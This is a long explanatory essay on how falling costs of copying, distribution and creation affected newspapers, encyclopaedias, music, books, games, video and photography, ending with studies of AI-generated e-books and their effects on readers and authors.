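In Stratechery's *Content and Community*, the analyst Ben Thompson uses the history of newspapers to explain the effects of AI. He says an idea has to be created, turned into a finished text or image, duplicated, distributed and consumed, and that the money is made at whichever step is hardest. Printing made duplication cheap, so distribution became the hardest step. The biggest paper in a city controlled distribution, and advertisers had little choice but to pay it. The internet let every newspaper reach readers worldwide, but those readers could now choose any other newspaper too. AI now makes it easy to turn an idea into a finished work, and Thompson concludes that content has become a commodity.

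The Pew Research Center estimates that US newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022. Classified advertising, the small notices for jobs, cars and flats, went first. Craigslist, a website that runs most such notices free, reached different cities at different times, so economists could separate its effect from the rest of the internet's. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, by Seamans and Zhu, finds that papers that relied more on classifieds had to cut their rates further when Craigslist arrived. Their subscription prices then rose and their circulation fell. The study estimates that newspapers lost $5 billion in total from 2000 to 2007, according to MediaPost's *Craigslist Costs Local Newspapers $5 Billion In Lost Ad Revs*. That is a little over $600 million a year, a modest part of the industry's decline, and the people placing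 the notices saved about as much as the papers lost.

Readers also lost news coverage, because Craigslist took classified advertising that had been paying for journalism. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) followed the site's spread across US counties between 1995 and 2009. They found that papers that depended on classifieds cut editorial staff, especially editors who covered politics, and published less political news. Fewer people read these papers, and people did not make up the difference by reading or watching news elsewhere. This drop in the supply of journalism is the opposite of Waldfogel's result for music.

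Free distribution did more lasting damage to news than to music, for several reasons. A label owns its recordings, and a fan of one song will not accept another in its place. Nobody owns the facts in a news story, so a rival can rewrite it within minutes, and by the next day few people want it. A streaming service could also license nearly all popular music from a handful of companies and sell it for one fee. Newspapers had no such collection to offer. Most put their articles online free in the 1990s, expecting to make money from advertising. *The New York Times* later switched to subscriptions and had more than 11 million subscribers by the end of 2024, but it can sell to the whole English-speaking world, which a paper in a town of 50,000 people can't do.

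Thompson's comparison fits some kinds of entertainment better than others. Most novels and songs never depended on a local monopoly, and their audiences pay for them more or less directly. The closest equivalent to classified advertising is work that buyers choose for its function, such as background music for videos or sleep. Bain expects AI to supply a cheap, royalty-free alternative to both. If composers rely on income from this work to support their other music, losing it could reduce the supply of music that AI does not compete with, as Craigslist reduced political reporting.

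### Encyclopaedias

Encyclopaedias may be a closer precedent for AI than either, because a cheap new work ruined the market for printed sets without anyone having to copy them.

*Encyclopaedia Britannica* sold 120,000 sets in the United States in 1990, its best year. *Strategy and the New Economics of Information* (Evans and Wurster, 1997) put the price of a set at $1,500 to $2,200 and the cost of printing, binding and delivering it at $200 to $300. Microsoft launched *Encarta* on CD-ROM in 1993, using text licensed from a less prestigious encyclopaedia. Few people would have called it better than *Britannica*, but it sold for $50 to $70, often came free with a computer, and cost about $1.50 a copy to make. By 1997, sales of printed *Britannica* sets had more than halved.

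*Encarta* did not last either. Wikipedia opened in 2001, written by volunteers and free to read. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 pairs of science articles, and they found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica, which disputed the method. Microsoft closed *Encarta* in 2009. Britannica stopped printing in 2012 and survived by selling teaching materials and online subscriptions. The encyclopaedia trade shrank to a fraction of its former revenue, but the public gained a reference work many times larger than any before it, a benefit that sales figures don't measure.

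Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian told the Britannica story in *Information Rules* (1998) as a warning about how far the price of information can fall once a rival appears. Applied to AI, the story suggests that a work can take most of the market without being as good as the best, though the parallel is strongest where one adequate work satisfies the need, as with a travel guide, a colouring book or a stock photograph of an office. A household needs only one encyclopaedia, so it can stop looking once it has a free one that is good enough, whereas someone who has enjoyed a novel usually wants another, perhaps by the same author.

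### "Free" and the zero marginal cost society

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, proposed a general law based on cases like these in *Free* (2009). He argued that competition pushes prices towards marginal cost, and the marginal cost of anything digital is close to zero and falling, so digital prices will end up at zero too. Companies would earn money from advertising, related products, or a small minority of customers who pay for a better version. He thought 5% of users could support the other 95%.

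He was right about the price of one more copy, as nobody pays extra to play another song on Spotify or watch another video on YouTube. But he misjudged how many people would pay for access. At the end of 2024, 263 million of Spotify's 675 million users (39%) were paying subscribers. According to IFPI, subscriptions brought in 51.2% of the world's recorded-music revenue that year and advertising 17.7%.

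The law failed because competition drives the price down to marginal cost only when rivals sell close substitutes, and copyright prevents anyone else from selling the same song. AI could make Anderson's forecast more accurate wherever a model can produce something buyers consider equivalent, even if the cost of a copy doesn't change.

Jeremy Rifkin went further in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). He expected near-zero marginal cost to spread from information to energy, manufacturing and education, through solar power, 3D printing and online courses. He predicted that profits would dwindle and that by about 2050 a "collaborative commons", in which people make and share things without a market, would organise much of economic life. Wikipedia and open-source software fit this description, and solar power has become as cheap as he hoped. But home 3D printing has remained a hobby, and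 in entertainment the people who share their work for free mostly do so on for-profit platforms such as YouTube, which took in $36 billion from advertising in 2024.

Thompson's account of newspapers explains this better than Rifkin's does. When anyone can publish, readers need help finding what they want, and the companies that help them, such as Google, collect the advertising money. Rifkin's deadline is still decades away, but so far free copying has shifted more profits to other companies than it has eliminated.

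Both books treat a very small cost as zero, and forecasts about AI do the same. In 2022, Thompson predicted in Stratechery's *DALL-E, the Metaverse, and Zero Marginal Content* that models would fill virtual worlds with content made for each visitor at almost no cost. But generating a new world for each visitor incurs an inference cost every time, whereas copying a finished song is almost free.

### Why cheap creation is different

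Free copying reduced what makers earned from existing works. It did not lower the cost of writing a novel or shooting a film, so that cost still limited how many people could enter the market. AI does lower it. Vázquez similarly contrasts Napster, which challenged how companies sold music, with AI, which challenges how people create it.

In the free-entry formula, piracy lowers revenue (R), while AI lowers the first-copy cost (F). Some titles disappear when piracy reduces revenue, but those that remain still cover their costs on average. With AI, more titles enter the market, so a producer who still has the old costs must earn far more than average to break even, even if total spending doesn't fall.

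The remedies for Napster and for AI songs also differ. A court could order Napster to block a particular song, and a legal service could win back its listeners by offering the same song more conveniently. In both cases the money went to whoever owned the recording. Most AI songs copy no particular recording, so blocking copies doesn't reduce their number, and on a subscription service each play can draw royalties from the same pool as human songs. The Napster comparison works much better for training, where companies did copy existing works without paying. Licences could settle that dispute and bring the makers of those works some income, but a licensed model can produce just as many new songs as an unlicensed one.

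## What happened when making and publishing became cheap?

Recording software, e-books, app stores, digital cameras and YouTube are closer precedents for AI than Napster, because they lowered the cost of making or releasing a work. Titles multiplied in all of these markets, and some of the new titles became hits. The effect on prices was less consistent. A downloaded song still cost about a dollar after the number of releases had tripled, while most mobile games ended up free.

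### Recorded music

*How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* (Waldfogel, 2017) cites an IFPI estimate that launching a new artist's album the traditional way cost about $1 million, including recording, a video, radio promotion and shipping. A musician can now record on a laptop and put a song on iTunes for about $10, not including promotion. The number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. Apple charged 99 cents for most songs from 2003, and between 69 cents and $1.29 from 2009. The additional songs had little effect on prices, probably because songs are poor substitutes for one another.

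*Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) estimated how much listeners gained from the extra releases under the random-draw model. It compared this with the gain if labels could predict each song's sales perfectly, in which case lower costs would add only songs less popular than any already released.

Aguiar and Waldfogel inferred each song's appeal from its share of digital sales, using data from 17 countries. They then forecast the appeal of songs new to the US market in 2011 from what a label could have known before release, such as the artist's past sales. The forecasting formula, which they fitted to the previous year's data, explained 32% of the variation in appeal. Since releases had tripled, they assumed that the two-thirds with the worst forecasts existed only because of cheap production. Those songs added $10.1 million to consumer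 surplus in 2011. If labels had been able to predict appeal perfectly, cheap production would have added only the two-thirds that sold worst, which were worth $0.5 million.

This twentyfold difference depends on how badly labels forecast. It shrinks to 13-fold with a better formula, and to under eightfold with one that explains 43% of the variation. Labels hear an artist before signing them, so they probably forecast better than the formula. The gain is also small, because listeners already had so many older songs to choose from. Counting all the extra songs released since 2000 raises it only to about $43 million, or 0.6% of a $7 billion market.

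Aguiar and Waldfogel also estimated how far the cost of a release must have fallen for the number of releases to triple. Their measure was the expected first-year revenue of the least promising song released, which fell about a hundredfold, from $1,800 to $19. Under the free-entry formula, the number of titles would have risen a hundredfold too. That is too high because the formula gives every title the same expected revenue, whereas most unreleased songs had poor prospects. Forecasts that AI will multiply titles in proportion to falling costs could be too high for the same reason, at least where makers care about revenue.

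Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, made a simpler version of the comparison for other media.

| Medium | Variation in success that the forecast explains | Gain from cheap production, as a multiple of the gain under perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 32% | 20 |
| Television series | 11% | 13 |
| Books (bestsellers only) | 22% | 9 |
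| Films | 57% | 4 |

Films gain least partly because budgets, genres and casts predict their success fairly well, even though the saying "nobody knows anything" comes from Hollywood.

Independent labels' share of the top-selling albums rose from about 12% to 35% between 2000 and 2010. Waldfogel assumes the major labels would have rejected these albums. This probably overstates the effect of cheap recording and distribution, which also gave artists less reason to sign with a major label. Sales of individual tracks remained very concentrated. In 2011, US listeners could buy 2.2 million tracks, but those outside the top 100,000 made up less than 5% of sales.

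### Books after the Kindle

Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader in November 2007 and let authors upload books without an agent or publisher. *Storming the Gatekeepers* (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2012) reports that the number of self-published titles in the United States rose from 61,000 in 2006 to 235,000 in 2011.

The average price of a fiction e-book fell from $9.10 in 2008 to $5.31 within about four years, while printed fiction stayed at about $18. Part of the fall came from lower costs, since each e-book cost a publisher about $2, compared with about $7 for a printed book. But self-published authors also charged much less. Their e-books among the top sellers averaged $2.41, about a quarter of what the five largest publishers charged, according to figures from the research firm Enders Analysis cited by Jane Friedman, who writes about the book trade. Enders described their readers as people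 who read many books in a genre and care more about price than reputation.

Between 2008 and 2012, the average price of all books fell by 10% and the number sold rose by 25%, so spending rose by about 12%. If price alone had caused the rise in sales, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2, high enough for lower prices to increase spending. But e-readers also made books easier to buy, so the true elasticity is probably lower.

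To see whether readers wanted the new titles, Waldfogel and Reimers counted the books on *USA Today*'s weekly list of 150 bestsellers that had begun as self-published works. There were almost none before 2011. By mid-2012 they made up about 10% of the list and 30% of its romance titles, and by 2014 their share of romance had passed 40%. The count includes books that publishers later bought, among them the best-selling of all, the *Fifty Shades* trilogy, which sold mostly after Random House had taken it over.

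More books also made the list each year, with 1,400 different titles in 2011 compared with about 1,000 to 1,100 in the late 1990s. This suggests that sales became less concentrated, although the number would also rise if books dropped off the list sooner. Waldfogel and Reimers looked for a decline in taste by estimating the share of bestseller sales that went to the *New York Times*' 100 notable books of the year. That share fell from 13% in 2000 to 3% in 2011, but it varied too much from year to year to establish a trend.

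Self-publishing also helped some authors who never used it. *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas* (Peukert and Reimers, 2018) examined more than 90,000 licence deals between authors and publishers from 2002 to 2015. Authors got better terms once they could credibly threaten to self-publish, and the fees came closer to what each book turned out to be worth.

Hviid, Jacques and Izquierdo Sanches argue that the market's main problem shifted from a shortage of books to the difficulty of judging them. Readers dealt with much of this problem themselves by reviewing books. Newspapers and trade magazines published about 50,000 book reviews in 2010, while by 2012 the website Goodreads had collected 10 million reader reviews of 700,000 titles. Reader reviews may help less with AI-written books, because a model can write fake reviews as cheaply as it writes books. AI-written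 books also have an easier start than the first Kindle books did, since, as Reimers and Waldfogel note, self-publishing is now an accepted route to commercial success.

### Mobile games

When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, any programmer could sell a game there for a small annual fee, without a publisher, a cartridge or space in a shop. The average price of the 300 most popular paid iPhone games fell from $2.01 in June 2010 to $1.44 a year later, according to figures reposted by the Apple news site iClarified. Over the same year, revenue from the most successful free games with in-app purchases grew tenfold. Appfigures' *Paid Apps are Dead* (2021) found that by September 2021, only 6% of the apps in Apple's store and 4% of those in Google's charged upfront.

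People can try a free game before they spend anything, which largely solves the problem of selling an experience good. The developer can also earn very different amounts from different players. Most pay nothing, and a few spend hundreds of dollars on extra lives, better equipment or costumes. Chris Anderson's forecast that a small paying minority would support everyone else worked out badly for music but describes mobile games well.

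Mobile games still earn a lot of money, even though the price of a game has fallen towards zero. Players spent $81.8 billion on them in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Apps beat games in mobile spend for the first time*. But little of this money reaches small developers. Cruz (2022), in *91% of App Revenue Comes from the Top 1% of Publishers*, reports that 460 companies, or 1% of the game publishers with any revenue, took 93% of game revenue in the first half of 2022. These companies averaged about $59 million each, while the other 46,000 averaged about $43,000, before paying for staff and advertising. Across all apps, the top 1% of publishers had been slowly losing revenue share since 2019.

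AI could push other entertainment in this direction where many makers offer close substitutes. But free-to-play depends on selling things inside the work, and a novel has no obvious equivalent of extra lives. Songs and novels also end, while a successful mobile game can keep the same players paying for years.

### Online video

Since 2005, YouTube has let anyone with a camera publish video worldwide, free for both the maker and the viewer. Its share of viewing on US television sets rose from about 6% in May 2021 to a record 15.8% in August 2026, twice that of Netflix, according to Nielsen figures in *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (Rijo, 2026). The combined share of broadcast and cable channels fell from 64% to 36% over the same period, though much of that loss went to Netflix and other subscription services. The figures leave out phones and computers,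 where people watch a great deal of YouTube. They also count everything on the site, including professional music videos and clips from television programmes.

Professional television grew alongside YouTube for years. Waldfogel counted about 100 new American series in 2000 and more than 250 a year by the mid-2010s, and viewers rated the best new shows of each year more highly than before. YouTube took viewing time from television but didn't stop the boom in expensive drama, which Netflix and its rivals were financing from subscriptions.

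Very few uploads find an audience. Ryan McGrady and colleagues sampled YouTube by generating random video addresses, and reported in 2023 that fewer than 4% of videos had reached 10,000 views, but these accounted for about 94% of all viewing. YouTube pays creators a share of the advertising revenue from their own videos, so an unwatched video takes nothing from other creators' income. A flood of AI videos would reduce a creator's income only by drawing away viewers or advertisers, or by making the creator's work harder to find.

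### Stock photographs

Companies that needed a picture for a brochure used to license one from an agency, often for hundreds of dollars. The website iStockphoto, which started in 2000, sold pictures by amateurs and part-time professionals for about a dollar. Shutterstock, a rival that sells subscriptions, had more than 300 million images by 2020. That year it cut its minimum payment to contributors to 10 cents per download.

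In a 2006 *Wired* article, Jeff Howe described how this affected Mark Harmel, a professional who had made about $69,000 from 100 stock photographs in 2000. Five years later, Harmel had more than 1,000 on sale and made $59,000, so his income per picture had fallen by more than 90%. Some buyers could never have afforded an agency, so part of the growth in sales was new demand.

Waldfogel's figures from US household surveys show a similar pattern for all photographers, including wedding, portrait and press photographers. Their number rose from 150,000 in 2000 to nearly 250,000 in 2016, but their total earnings did not rise, so average earnings fell by about 40% or more. Average earnings also fell for musicians, for writers, and for actors, producers and directors, although each group's total earnings rose.

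Waldfogel thinks the averages fell largely because more people with low earnings joined these occupations. Earnings at the middle and top of each group stayed roughly stable, while those at the bottom fell sharply. This cannot explain the whole decline, because the lowest earners receive so little of the total earnings that a fall in their pay barely changes the average. Besides competition from microstock, photographers faced staff cuts at newspapers and customers who had begun to take their own pictures on phones.

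### The crash of 1983

Sales of home video games in North America fell from about $3.2 billion in 1983 to around $100 million in 1985. People who fear a flood of AI content sometimes cite this crash because many bad games were released just before it. Atari had expected to be the only company making games for its 2600 console, but in 1979 several of its programmers left to found Activision. Atari sued them and settled in 1982. Dozens of companies then entered the market, including a subsidiary of the cereal maker Quaker Oats. Buyers could not tell good cartridges from bad ones in the shop. When publishers went bankrupt and could not take back unsold stock, shops cut $35 games to $5, and few people would pay full price for anything else.

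Historians of the industry also blame Atari's own decisions. By most accounts it made more copies of *Pac-Man* than there were consoles to play them on, and it rushed out *E.T.* after about five weeks of programming. Too many incompatible consoles were competing, and Commodore had started a price war that made home computers, which could also play games, about as cheap as consoles. The flood of games alone seems a poor explanation for the collapse, because Britain had no comparable one even though large numbers of its teenagers were writing home computer games at the time, some of which publishers sold for £1.99.

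The mechanism does not apply well to digital goods, because an online store has no unsold stock to dump. The Atari 2600 had a few hundred games when its market collapsed, while the mobile games market has survived 225,000 releases in a single year, according to a Sensor Tower graphic that AppleInsider reproduces. The recovery may be more relevant than the crash. Nintendo entered the American market in 1985 with a chip that blocked unlicensed cartridges, and it limited most publishers to five games a year. Amazon's daily upload limit is a mild version of the same remedy.

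### Computer-generated imagery

When creation gets cheaper, studios sometimes make more elaborate titles rather than more of them. *Jurassic Park* (1993) contained about six minutes of computer-generated dinosaurs and cost $63 million. *Avengers: Endgame* (2019) had about 2,500 effects shots and cost roughly $350 million, about three times as much after inflation. Any given effect was far cheaper by then, but studios used the savings to add more and better effects. Stars' pay also accounts for part of the increase. Similarly, the graphics researcher Jim Blinn noticed that as computers got faster, artists made their images more complicated, so a frame took about as long to render as before.

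Studios behave this way because films compete for the same weekend audience. If one studio's dinosaurs look better, the others have to match them, within the limits of the revenue they expect. In the free-entry model, makers spend their savings on additional titles, but the big studios spent theirs on improving each title.

The free-entry model worked better for low-budget films. Digital cameras good enough for a cinema release appeared around 2005 at about 1% of the price of earlier ones. Waldfogel points out that this saving made no real difference to a $100 million film but mattered a great deal to people without a studio's money. The number of features made in the United States each year rose from about 500 in 1990 to nearly 3,000 in 2010, though the growth started well before those cameras appeared. Independent films' share of box-office and DVD revenue doubled to about 40% between 2000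 and 2012, but some "independents", such as the company behind *The Hunger Games*, had budgets in the tens of millions. AI may likewise lead to many more cheap films without reducing the cost of the most expensive ones.

### A person still made each work

In all of these markets, somebody still had to write the book, play the song or take the photograph. The Kindle removed most of the publisher's costs, but not the cost of the author's time. Waldfogel and Reimers estimated that cost by assuming that a novel takes six months to write, a conservative figure based on Stephen King's output of about two a year. Six months of work comes to $7,250 at the US minimum wage and about $27,000 at average pay.

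The need for human time limited the number of titles. It also kept out some of the worst ones, because few people will spend six months on a book they don't believe in. Neither limit applies to fully AI-generated works. AI-assisted works still take time, depending on how much the person leaves to the model. When self-published authors took sales from established ones, the money still went to people who wrote books. When a fully AI-generated book takes a sale, the money goes to whoever used the model to make it and, through fees, to the model's developer.

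Of Waldfogel's four occupations, photography most closely resembled AI, since taking one more picture needs very little time and a single contributor can upload thousands. It was also the only one in which total earnings did not rise. This is weak evidence because many other causes were at work, but it suggests that makers do worse when each work takes less labour.

The benefit to audiences may not carry over to AI either. Listeners gained from cheap recording because labels had been rejecting musicians whom people turned out to like. Some of the self-published books may also have gone unpublished for years. AI opens the market to a different group, people with good ideas who cannot write or play well enough to carry them out. How much audiences gain will depend on how many such people there are and how much of what was good in their ideas survives in the finished work.

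## Do cheap AI works displace human ones in books and images?

The best evidence on how cheap AI works affect audiences and existing sellers comes from e-books and stock images, where many individuals were selling through big open platforms before generative AI arrived. It shows that human works lost sales in both markets, though the evidence is clearer for images than for books, and that buyers gained something as well.

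Books are harder to study because nobody outside Amazon knows which ones contain AI text. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated content, though not AI assistance, and it doesn't show the declarations to shoppers. Researchers therefore have to infer AI use from the text.

### Finding AI text in books

Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon for new English-language e-books in 30 categories, month by month, and took a random sample of about 331,000 to represent the ten million published between 2020 and 2025. They ran a 1,000-word preview of 48,193 of these through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Amazon gained about 100,000 new e-books a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. The share with detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023 and 45% during 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

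Growth varied widely by genre. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, the number of new travel books grew ninefold, sports books nearly sevenfold and self-help books fivefold. Romance tripled, while general literature and fiction grew by only about 30%.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied a narrower group of books in more depth. They ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels from January 2023 to March 2026, about 60% of them romances, through the same detector. Pangram splits a text into short windows and labels each one. It labelled every window human in 62.9% of the novels. It flagged AI text in up to a quarter of the windows in another 17.1% of the novels, and in more than a quarter of the windows in the remaining 20%.

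These shares are lower than Reimers and Waldfogel's for several reasons. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out non-fiction, where AI has spread fastest. They also dropped titles that never ranked among Amazon's 1.5 million best sellers, which excludes books that almost nobody buys. Their figures are also averages over three years in which the use of AI was rising. Neither study separates fully AI-generated books from AI-assisted ones, so "flagged" here means only that the detector found AI text.

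In Pangram's own tests, its detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. Reimers and Waldfogel provide a more independent check on false alarms. Hardly anyone could have written a book with a language model before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the detector flagged almost none of their 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022. The share flagged since then also closely matches what we would expect if AI accounted for all the growth in releases.

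Even a tiny error rate matters when a single window is enough to flag a book. Suppose a novel splits into 250 windows, each with a 0.04% chance of a false alarm. About one in ten entirely human novels would then have at least one flagged window, so a good part of the 17.1% with light AI text could be human. Crossing the 25% line would take 63 false alarms in one book, which is almost impossible unless the detector consistently mistakes an author's style for AI. The 20% figure, which uses that line, is therefore much more reliable, but it depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 10% gives 25% of titles, and a cut-off of 50% gives 15%.

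AI text that a detector misses is harder to check for. A book may be counted as human-written if its writer heavily edited an AI draft or used software to disguise it. The same may happen if the writer wrote the opening pages and left the rest to a model, and the detector sees only the preview. If the most skilful users of AI are also the hardest to detect, both studies understate how well books with AI text do.

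### What readers gained

Most flagged books had very few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel measure use by the number of customer ratings, which correlates at about 0.6 with estimated sales seven months after release. Flagged books averaged 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for the others, though many of the others had been on sale for longer. Adjusting for age and comparing books from the same category and month narrowed the gap to 61%.

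Some of the new producers work at a scale that no human writer could match. In the eight small subcategories where Reimers and Waldfogel collected every title, the tenth most prolific author of 2025 released more than 100 books, compared with about 20 for the tenth most prolific author of a year previously. One author had 456 titles in the sample, which had received 37 ratings in total.

In a sample that followed authors from book to book, 2023 books flagged for AI use drew 89% fewer ratings than others. Part of that gap arose because weaker authors were more likely to use AI. Among books by the same author, the difference was about 35%, and it shrank over the next two years. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the improvement mainly to better models, since they found no clear sign that authors did better with practice.

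With so many more books, the number with a moderate readership still grew. The 200 most-used new books in each category each month were about as popular as before, but lower-ranked books were more popular than earlier books at the same ranks. Sales at these lower ranks are modest. In the January version of the paper, a book ranked 1,000th in its category and month sells an average of 397 copies over five years, and the typical one sells 57.

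The paper's estimate of what this is worth to readers has fallen sharply across versions. The table shows the change in consumer surplus under each comparison. The middle rows come from NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a short summary of the research.

| Version | Comparison | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | releases of 2023–25 instead of 2020–22, in their actual numbers | +21% |
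| | the same, with double the earlier number of books | +24% |
| | the same, with triple the earlier number | +53% |
| NBER summary, May 2026 | actual numbers | about +5% |
| | triple the earlier number | about +10% |
| Revised paper, May 2026 | 2023 releases with and without flagged books | +0.4% |
| | 2024 releases with and without flagged books | +3.3% |
| | 2025 releases with and without flagged books | +7.2% |

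The January abstract described the gain as "a quarter to a half" in a steady state, in which every book on sale would have come from the same process as those of 2023 to 2025. That version did not use AI detection, so its estimate of AI's effect included the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods.

Reimers and Waldfogel simulated a tripling of books by drawing at random from everything released in 2023–25 until they had three times as many as in 2020–22, which also increased the number of human books. Releases actually rose from 3.6 million to 6.7 million. If human output stayed at 3.6 million, as their later results suggest, human books were about 54% of the 2023–25 releases. Tripling the earlier total gives 10.8 million books, of which 5.8 million would be human. That is about 2.2 million more human books than were actually released, and the extra ones include duplicates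 of best-sellers counted as new titles. Since human books account for most of the use, this must have inflated the simulated gain considerably.

The revised paper removes the flagged books from a single year's releases and keeps human output at its actual level. It also avoids comparing old books with recent ones, whose eventual number of ratings has to be predicted. Judging by the NBER figures, the estimate seems to have shrunk even under the original design, though the summary gives no reason. Reimers and Waldfogel now say only that flagged books raised surplus "modestly".

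The 7% for 2025 is the most credible of these numbers, but it covers only the surplus from that year's new releases. Readers can also choose from every book published earlier, so the gain across all reading is much smaller.

### What authors earned

Chakrabarty and colleagues matched the novels in their sample to daily Amazon sales up to June 2026, using a panel kept by one of the five largest publishers. Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles, but only 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue over each book's launch period. They made up 10% of the best-selling 5% of titles. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of them took in $643,000 before Amazon's cut, from about 80,000 sales.

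In the study's sample, the number of novels with any sales grew 19.2-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by 54%. Much of this would have happened without AI. The sample contains only novels released since January 2023, so only about 380 books could sell in the first quarter, and all of them were new. By the first quarter of 2026, the whole sample was on sale and most of it was no longer new.

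Revenue per book can fall without any author being worse off. In a hypothetical market, 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $250 in every later quarter. By the thirteenth quarter, 13 times as many books are selling as in the first, but total revenue is only four times as high, so revenue per book has fallen by 69%. Any sample that starts empty and contains books that sell best when new will show the same pattern.

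Comparing books over a fixed period after launch gives much better evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared novels released in 2023 with those released in 2025, counting each book's revenue from pre-orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale. A 2025 novel has as long to sell as a 2023 one, so the build-up of older books does not affect the result. Among novels with no AI text, revenue per selling book fell in seven of the eight genre groups, so the addition of weak AI novels can't be the only reason the average fell.

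Something other than AI could still have reduced what these novels earned. AI use was already growing in 2024, yet revenue per book rose that year in every group before falling. A few best-sellers can also move the average for a small genre such as science fiction, which has only about 450 novels in the sample for the whole period. The average for human novels could also fall because successful writers started using AI and left the human group. But Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors were more likely to adopt AI. Their departure should have raised the human average, which makes the fall harder to dismiss.

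The differences between genres lend some support to the idea that AI was responsible. Revenue per human novel rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the exception among the eight genre groups and the one where AI arrived latest and spread least. But a shift in readers' tastes towards fantasy would produce the same result, and one genre isn't enough evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

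Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared months and genres by the share of the catalogue made up of novels with substantial AI text. Human novels held about 88% of the top 25 places among the sampled books where that share was lowest, and about 63% where it was highest. This is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks, because the number of places is fixed. If more of the competing books use AI, human novels will hold fewer places even when their sales are growing.

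### Kindle Unlimited

Many of these novels reach readers through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. For about $12 a month, subscribers can read as much as they like from a catalogue that grew from 600,000 titles in 2014 to more than five million in 2025. About half of the e-books in Reimers and Waldfogel's January sample were in the catalogue. Each month Amazon sets the size of a fund and divides it among authors in proportion to the pages subscribers read. In recent years, authors have received a little under half a cent a page.

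This is a royalty pool, so AI and human novels are paid from the same fund for each page read. An AI novel that nobody opens receives nothing. A human author loses money when subscribers read AI novels instead of pages they would otherwise have read in that author's books, or when total reading grows faster than the fund and lowers the rate per page.

Subscribers also pay nothing extra to try a book by an unknown author, which should help AI novels. The sales figures are consistent with that. The lead of human novels over those with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller in sales and 8.4 points smaller in revenue in the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited titles than in those with the fewest. But the comparison covers only some of the eight genre groups, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the subscription from other differences between genres such as romance and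 general fiction.

The revenue figures have a related weakness because Chakrabarty and colleagues multiply units by price, and the sales panel doesn't separate subscription reading from purchases. A subscriber who reads a $4.99 novel doesn't pay $4.99 for it, and the author is paid for the pages read. The figures therefore measure demand at list price better than they measure the author's earnings.

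### The language of the successful AI novels

The AI novels that sold well overlap more with existing books than their human competitors do. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched each novel for expressions of at least five words that occur in no more than five other volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a web collection of 4.7 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These limits exclude everyday phrases but include expressions such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture". The researchers then calculated what share of each novel's words belonged to at least one such expression.

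Among the 50 highest-earning novels with substantial AI text, the overlap share was 45.0%, compared with 37.7% among the 50 highest-earning novels with none. The gap narrowed to 4.3 points among the top 200 of each group. Within the AI group, novels that earned ten times as much had an overlap share 7.6 points higher. Human novels showed no clear relationship between overlap and revenue, but the difference between the two groups' relationships was only marginally significant (p = 0.063).

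In a third group, 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards, the share was only 19.1%. On this measure, human genre novels are much closer to AI novels than to prize-winning ones, so it may largely capture how formulaic the prose is. Romance readers often like familiar phrasing, whoever wrote it. The overlap also doesn't show that a model copied any particular book, and some of the matching books may be recent enough to contain AI text too.

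### Readers can gain while authors lose

Reimers and Waldfogel report that AI made readers better off and didn't displace established authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that human-written novels earn less. These findings can be reconciled because the first study measures readers' gain and authors' output, while the second measures revenue.

Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT released more books from 2024 onwards, and Reimers and Waldfogel's latest abstract describes these authors' non-AI output as stable. But an author can write as many books as before and earn less from each, and might make up for the loss by publishing faster with AI. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, 385 authors published more novels with substantial AI text after their first, and 287 of them increased their monthly output.

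The demand model behind the 7% estimate in fact implies some loss for human authors, although Reimers and Waldfogel don't calculate it. Suppose flagged books receive a share a of the use of a year's releases, and σ again measures how closely books substitute for one another. When people buy only a small fraction of the books they might have bought, as in this calibration, adding the flagged books multiplies consumer surplus by

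(1 − a)^−(1−σ)

and multiplies the use of the other books by

(1 − a)^σ

The published surplus figures for 2025 all fit a value of about 12% for *a*. With that value, the two expressions give the results below.

| Substitution between books (σ) | Readers' gain | Fall in use of unflagged books |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 3% |
| 0.443 (main estimate) | 7.2% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 9% |

The more closely AI books substitute for human ones, the less readers gain and the more authors lose. If a reader finds an AI romance nearly the same as the human one it replaces, having both on sale adds little for that reader, but the human author still loses the sale. We would therefore expect readers to gain only a little if AI books mostly drew them away from existing ones. The losses in the table follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them directly.

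Reimers and Waldfogel find that the use of human books stayed roughly stable, but Chakrabarty and colleagues find that launch revenue per human novel fell. This may be partly because the first study covers every kind of book, including those from traditional publishers, while the second covers the self-published genres where AI novels compete most directly. The studies also use different averages. If a few best-sellers earned less, the average revenue in the second study could fall noticeably, but the average logarithm of use in the first would hardly change. A 5% fall might also be too small to detect in Reimers and Waldfogel's data.

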